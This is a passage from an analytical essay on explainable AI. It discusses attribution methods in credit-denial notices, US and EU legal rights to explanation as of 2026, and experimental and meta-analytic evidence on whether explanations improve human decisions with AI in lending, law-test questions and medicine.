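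Ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone would fix this example but fail in another. Suppose instead that a penalty of 8 applies if the history is short or utilisation is high, and this applicant has both problems. Correcting either leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero and the notice again lists delinquency and inquiries. Shapley values work better here because they give 4 each to short history and high utilisation, but an applicant who fixed only one of them would still gain nothing.

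Shanklin and colleagues ask lenders who use the Shapley ranking to justify letting a factor's share of a joint effect decide whether the applicant hears about it, but they do not propose a replacement. A notice could avoid both errors by stating combinations, such as "either of these corrections would be enough" or "you would need to correct both". The lender can verify such statements by running the model. With dozens of factors, though, many such statements may be true, and the lender would again have to choose which to mention.

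### The law at the end of 2026

The CFPB once gave more explicit guidance on AI in two circulars. The first, from 2022, stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. The second, issued in 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (2024), warned that lenders can rely on reasons from the official sample form only if those reasons are specific and are the principal ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal did not change the regulation or its official interpretation, so American lenders must still give accurate reasons, and the interpretation contains no exception for complicated models.

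A larger change came with a final rule on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

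In the redlining example, a truthful notice would name the applicant's district. Under the 2026 rule, that applicant can no longer rely only on harm to an ethnic group, and would need evidence that the lender used ethnicity or chose the district because of ethnicity. A conditional attribution that credits ethnicity only because it matches district would not provide that evidence.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations sued over the rule on October 29, 2026. This is the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

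The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. It mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what the GDPR requires.

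On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

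The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that is unrelated to the model. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. An authority with access to the model can check such a counterfactual with one query. But the judgment does not specify which counterfactual a company must give when several are true.

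Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The explanation must clearly and meaningfully describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no measure of an explanation's faithfulness and no procedure for checking it.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would not delay Article 86 itself, but it would delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR provision covers only solely automated decisions, so the right may matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's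 advice.

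## Whether explanations help people do anything better

Researchers usually test whether explanations are useful by giving people one of four tasks: predicting the model's output, detecting its errors, relying on it only when it is right, or making better decisions with it than either the person or the model makes alone. Doing any of these well is different from trusting the model more.

Suppose the bank's loan officers review 100 applications, and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them. The officers either lend or refuse, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. In this invented example, explanations raise trust but lower accuracy:

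| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 5 |
| All recommendations followed | 84 | 93 |
| Right decisions | 88 | 83 |

The officers who see explanations follow the model more often than those who see only its recommendation, and they make five fewer right decisions. They still do better than the model alone, so a study without the recommendation-only group would make the explanations look successful.

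More generally, let $p$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $a$ the rate at which people follow right advice, and $r$ the rate at which they reach the right answer despite wrong advice. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1 - p)\,r$$

In the example, explanations raise $a$ by 2.5 percentage points and lower $r$ by 35, so accuracy changes by 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 35 = −5 points. If the model were right in 95% of cases, the same changes in behaviour would raise accuracy by about 0.6 points. Whether an explanation helps can therefore depend on how accurate the model is, and experimenters sometimes set that accuracy by choosing the cases.

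### What the meta-analyses find

Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments, drawn from 27 articles, in which people chose between fixed options. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people with no AI. The standardised difference was 0.52, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of the unaided group to about the 70th. But most of that benefit came from the predictions. People who saw predictions with explanations did better than people who saw only predictions by a standardised difference of 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants), equivalent to a move from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

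Even the pooled estimate of 0.09 may be too high. The difference was 0.05 in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, which chance could explain, and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled estimate fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero. The estimates for attributions (0.11), explanations that show similar cases (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not differ significantly.

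The small average does not seem to come mainly from large benefits in some studies cancelling out large harms in others, because most of the variation between studies came from five unusual results, and the average was still only 0.10 without them. The analysis leaves out developers who use explanations to debug a model.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied a harder standard, synergy, which requires a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two working alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the combination did worse on average, by 0.23 on the same kind of scale, and explanations made no reliable difference.

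*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those results and suggested a reason. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, so those participants could not learn when to trust the AI.

| Participants received | Results | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback on each answer | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
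| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The idea is plausible, because someone who sees outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong predictions. This would work even with false explanations, like the random highlights Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. But Berger and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that explanations increase synergy only with feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any feedback, and no experiment varied it, so the two rows may differ because the tasks differed. The figures also compare a team with its better member, so they do not isolate what the explanations contributed.

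Feedback would be hard to arrange at the bank. A loan officer learns whether a borrower defaults only months or years later, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Explanations that people can check

The most encouraging recent result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to draw conclusions from short written arguments. Everyone saw an answer from ChatGPT-5, which the researchers arranged to be right on 60% of the questions. One group of 20 saw only the answer, and the other three groups received something extra.

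| Support | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, and only the group that saw them did better than the AI alone. By the formula above, 16 of those points came from following the AI's right answers more often and 8 from correcting its wrong ones. The group still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

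The same researchers found nothing similar with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. The explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

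In a further experiment with 100 people, accuracy on the puzzles rose from 24.6% without AI support to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no kind of explanation helped significantly more than the AI's answer alone. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, although that difference could be due to chance.

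One likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check an LSAT explanation against sentences in the question, whereas checking a verbal description of a visual pattern more or less requires solving the puzzle. Fok and Weld (2024) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification. Mazes are an exception, since following a marked route takes less effort than finding one. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. How often participants accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake.

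The LSAT result needs replication. Each group had 20 people, there was no group without AI, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which is probably a copying mistake. The result also conflicts with an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, from which Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations. In that experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve the team's accuracy. The results may differ because the newer explanations were better written.

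The LSAT experiment doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. A reader who wants the right answer needs a sound argument for it, whether or not ChatGPT-5 used that argument to reach its answer. But someone refused a loan wants to know what determined the decision, so faithfulness matters a great deal to them.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that explanations are useful when they give people information they don't already have. It reanalyses two experiments to measure how much explanations improved people's accuracy. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive text, but they barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what was already clear from the text. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

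People are sometimes better off with the evidence itself. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers checked factual claims with an AI's advice. Some saw an explanation of its verdict, some an explanation of its uncertainty, and some only a number for its uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had seen an explanation. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while the others were more likely to use the evidence. These are self-reports, which may differ from what improved participants' decisions.

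*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checked an AI's answers faster, with no overall loss of accuracy, when they had either the relevant passages from a document or a language model's explanation. But the explanations also raised trust in the AI that had written the answers, and people relied on it more when the answer was a list or a summary, which is harder to check. The passages therefore seem safer than the explanations.

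### Trust rises more easily than accuracy

Many recent studies measure what people think of an explanation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), programmers' average trust in an AI reviewer rose from 3.41 without explanations to 3.99 with full ones. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added a language model's commentary to the output of existing explanation methods. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and perceived trust rose significantly in six. We can't tell from either result whether anyone caught more errors. In the invented loan example above, trust rose while the officers caught fewer.

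Observing behaviour is better than asking about trust, but it also doesn't necessarily show whether people make better decisions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how much participants relied on a model after seeing counterfactuals. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased reliance significantly, and the effect vanished when the researchers hid key features. More reliance is an improvement only if people rely mostly on the model's correct predictions.

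Medicine has the largest collection of such evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of AI models for medical images. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and only two found that they did. Both used designs meant to prevent uncritical acceptance, such as presenting contrasting explanations. In one of the other four, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

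The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better diagnoses, but the AI's predictions account for some of the improvement. In one of the 23, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well, but the 0.8-point gain from adding the map could be due to chance. In the only real-time deployment among the stronger studies, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with GradCAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. Most of the other evidence is even weaker, because 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer.

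*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, includes 13 studies that measured performance. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

In a medical experiment often cited as evidence that explanations do harm, a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations failed to prevent it. Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases, and showed some of them predictions from a deliberately biased model. Compared with clinicians' accuracy without any AI, accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased predictions alone and by 9.1 points when they also saw explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites the 9.1-point fall, but that figure combines the effects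 of the biased predictions and the explanations. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

### Predicting a model and finding its faults

People can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked about 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Those who could see the calculation of a model with only a few features predicted its output best. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and people who could see a model's calculation were worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These models were interpretable, so Rudin's remedy does not guarantee usefulness either.

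There is little evidence on whether explanations help people predict the behavior of other models. Mayne and colleagues found that a language model's stated reasons helped observers predict its other answers, but the observers were also language models.

There is a stronger case that explanations help developers, who can change the model and test whatever an explanation suggests. In the husky experiment, students who saw LIME's explanations noticed that the classifier might rely on snow. The experiment favoured LIME in one respect, because snow is easy to see and name once a picture highlights it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) tested harder cases. It found that attribution methods could reveal a model's reliance on a misleading background, but people asked to identify defective models relied mostly on the models' predictions and made little use of the attributions.

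A 2022 follow-up, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious cue to someone who didn't already know what it was. The researchers trained image models that verifiably relied on a planted cue. Attributions, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training examples were all ineffective at revealing it, especially when the cue was something like a slight blur, which has no location for a map to highlight. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue it did not use. An engineer who already suspects blur can test for it without an explanation, by sharpening the images and running the model again. Explanations would be more useful if they revealed cues the engineer hadn't thought of, but these methods did not do so reliably.

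### What practitioners say

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, who include Rudin, published a position paper in July 2026 called *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They surveyed 43 people about a recent project that involved explaining a model. The main results cover the 34 who had used post-hoc methods, of whom 24 worked in academia and six in industry. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

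| Question | Answer | Respondents, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the explanation for? | Understanding patterns in data | 20 |
| | Enhancing trust | 20 |
| | Debugging or improving the model | 18 |
| | Complying with regulations | 3 |
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| | Popular | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 10 |
| How did you check it was correct? | Compared it with expert knowledge | 15 |
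| | Sanity checks suited to the field | 13 |
| | A quantitative measure | 12 |
| | A user study | 4 |
| | Did not check | 8 |
| What was difficult? | Knowing how to check its quality | 15 |
| | Understanding the results or explaining them to users | 15 |
| | Fitting it into existing work | 13 |

The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Five of the eight people who did not check assumed the explanation was correct because it matched their expectations. The 24 people who had used attributions also agreed little about tools, naming 16 different techniques.

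Most respondents nevertheless said the method had helped them achieve their goals. Fifteen said it had helped significantly, 11 moderately, five slightly and one not at all, while two said the question did not apply. Since 26 people reported at least moderate help and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, at least seven must have said both. They may be right that the explanations helped, because someone can fix a bug without measuring faithfulness. But when the goal was to enhance trust, a convincing false explanation would also have achieved it.

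Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. The sample is also small and mostly academic, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. All nine respondents who used only interpretable models reported moderate or significant help, but nine is too few for a comparison.

The position paper also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, 56% as reporting tests of faithfulness and 11% as reporting a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That error rate makes the 11% figure uncertain, though the 77% figure would hardly change.

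### Three proposals for the field

In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues argued in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining complex models after the fact. Their central argument is that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful overwhelms its readers, while one simple enough to understand misrepresents the model. They propose that experts test and certify AI systems instead, much as doctors rely on paracetamol because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. They would keep research on models' internal workings for specialists, and they accept that explanation tools can help developers with debugging.

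The pooled difference of 0.09 supports their view that explanations do little for the average user. The dilemma is too strong, since a narrow statement such as a counterfactual can be both simple and exactly true. Certification also serves a different need, because a doctor using a model certified to be right in 95% of cases still can't tell whether today's prediction is among the other 5%. The LSAT experiment suggests that an explanation people can check sometimes helps with that. None of these experiments compared users given explanations with users of a certified system, so the poor results for explanations are not yet evidence that certification would do better.

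Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to keep studying post-hoc explanations but to settle definitions and uses before inventing more methods. Haufe and colleagues similarly call for formal problem definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues want each paper to state precisely what its explanations are for, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real application, and try the explanations on the people who would use them. Because trials with users are slow, they suggest finding automatic measures that predict how well people perform a particular task. For example, the bank could check whether explanations with better deletion scores help its officers catch more wrong recommendations.

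They consider the objection that theory often follows practice, as in deep learning, where engineers built successful networks before anyone understood them. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions kept getting more accurate, and that research on explanations has no such signal. The meta-analyses support their reply. If hundreds of new methods had made people much better at using AI, the average improvement across 7,706 participants ought to be more than a few percentile points.

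A precisely defined explanation may still not be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues present counterfactuals as a model of a well-defined explanation, but counterfactuals had the lowest estimate in Haag's analysis, at −0.02. That estimate is imprecise, and counterfactuals are better suited to telling a borrower what to change than to helping someone classify cases. This supports the other half of the proposal, to test each kind of explanation on the task it is meant for.

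*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for a use of explanations that most of these experiments did not test. Scientists may explain a model to learn about the world, and science has always advanced through simplifications that are not strictly true. The argument rests on two principles. The first, "mediated understanding", is that knowledge comes from a cycle in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis, which experts interpret and test against data. The second, "bounded factivity", is that an explanation can be partly false as long as its users state where it simplifies and claim nothing beyond those limits.

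In one example, Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in slices of pancreas. Most research on the disease focuses on beta cells, which make insulin, but explanations of the best model highlighted two other cell types and nerve structures instead. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and fat cells, which was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index.

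This defence withstands much of the criticism of validity, because the final claim is about distances in tissue, which anyone can measure without the model. If the explanation had highlighted a suppressor variable, direct measurement could have shown that the variable was unrelated to the disease. The evidence for the discovery therefore comes from the measurement, and the explanation only suggested where to look.

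To show that explanations are good at suggesting leads, we would need to know how many of their suggestions fail, and whether experts would find as many leads from random maps or from the slides alone. We can't learn either from one success. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and not giving measurable criteria for "bounded factivity."

In reply to Rudin, Oh also argues that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, so accepting one and rejecting the other is inconsistent. The comparison works for a scientist, who cares about the world, but not for the refused borrower. If the bank decides with an interpretable model, that model's calculation is the actual basis of the refusal, even if the model describes poorly who repays loans.

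Some outputs may need no explanation. Robbins argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether an AI made it, so refusing a loan calls for reasons but many low-risk uses of AI do not. Robbins also argued that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and concluded that such a person could program those considerations directly and do without machine learning. That conclusion goes too far, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than writing down all the good ones. For example, a doctor who learns that a model relies on a hospital's watermark knows that something is wrong, even if the doctor couldn't write a program that reads X-rays.
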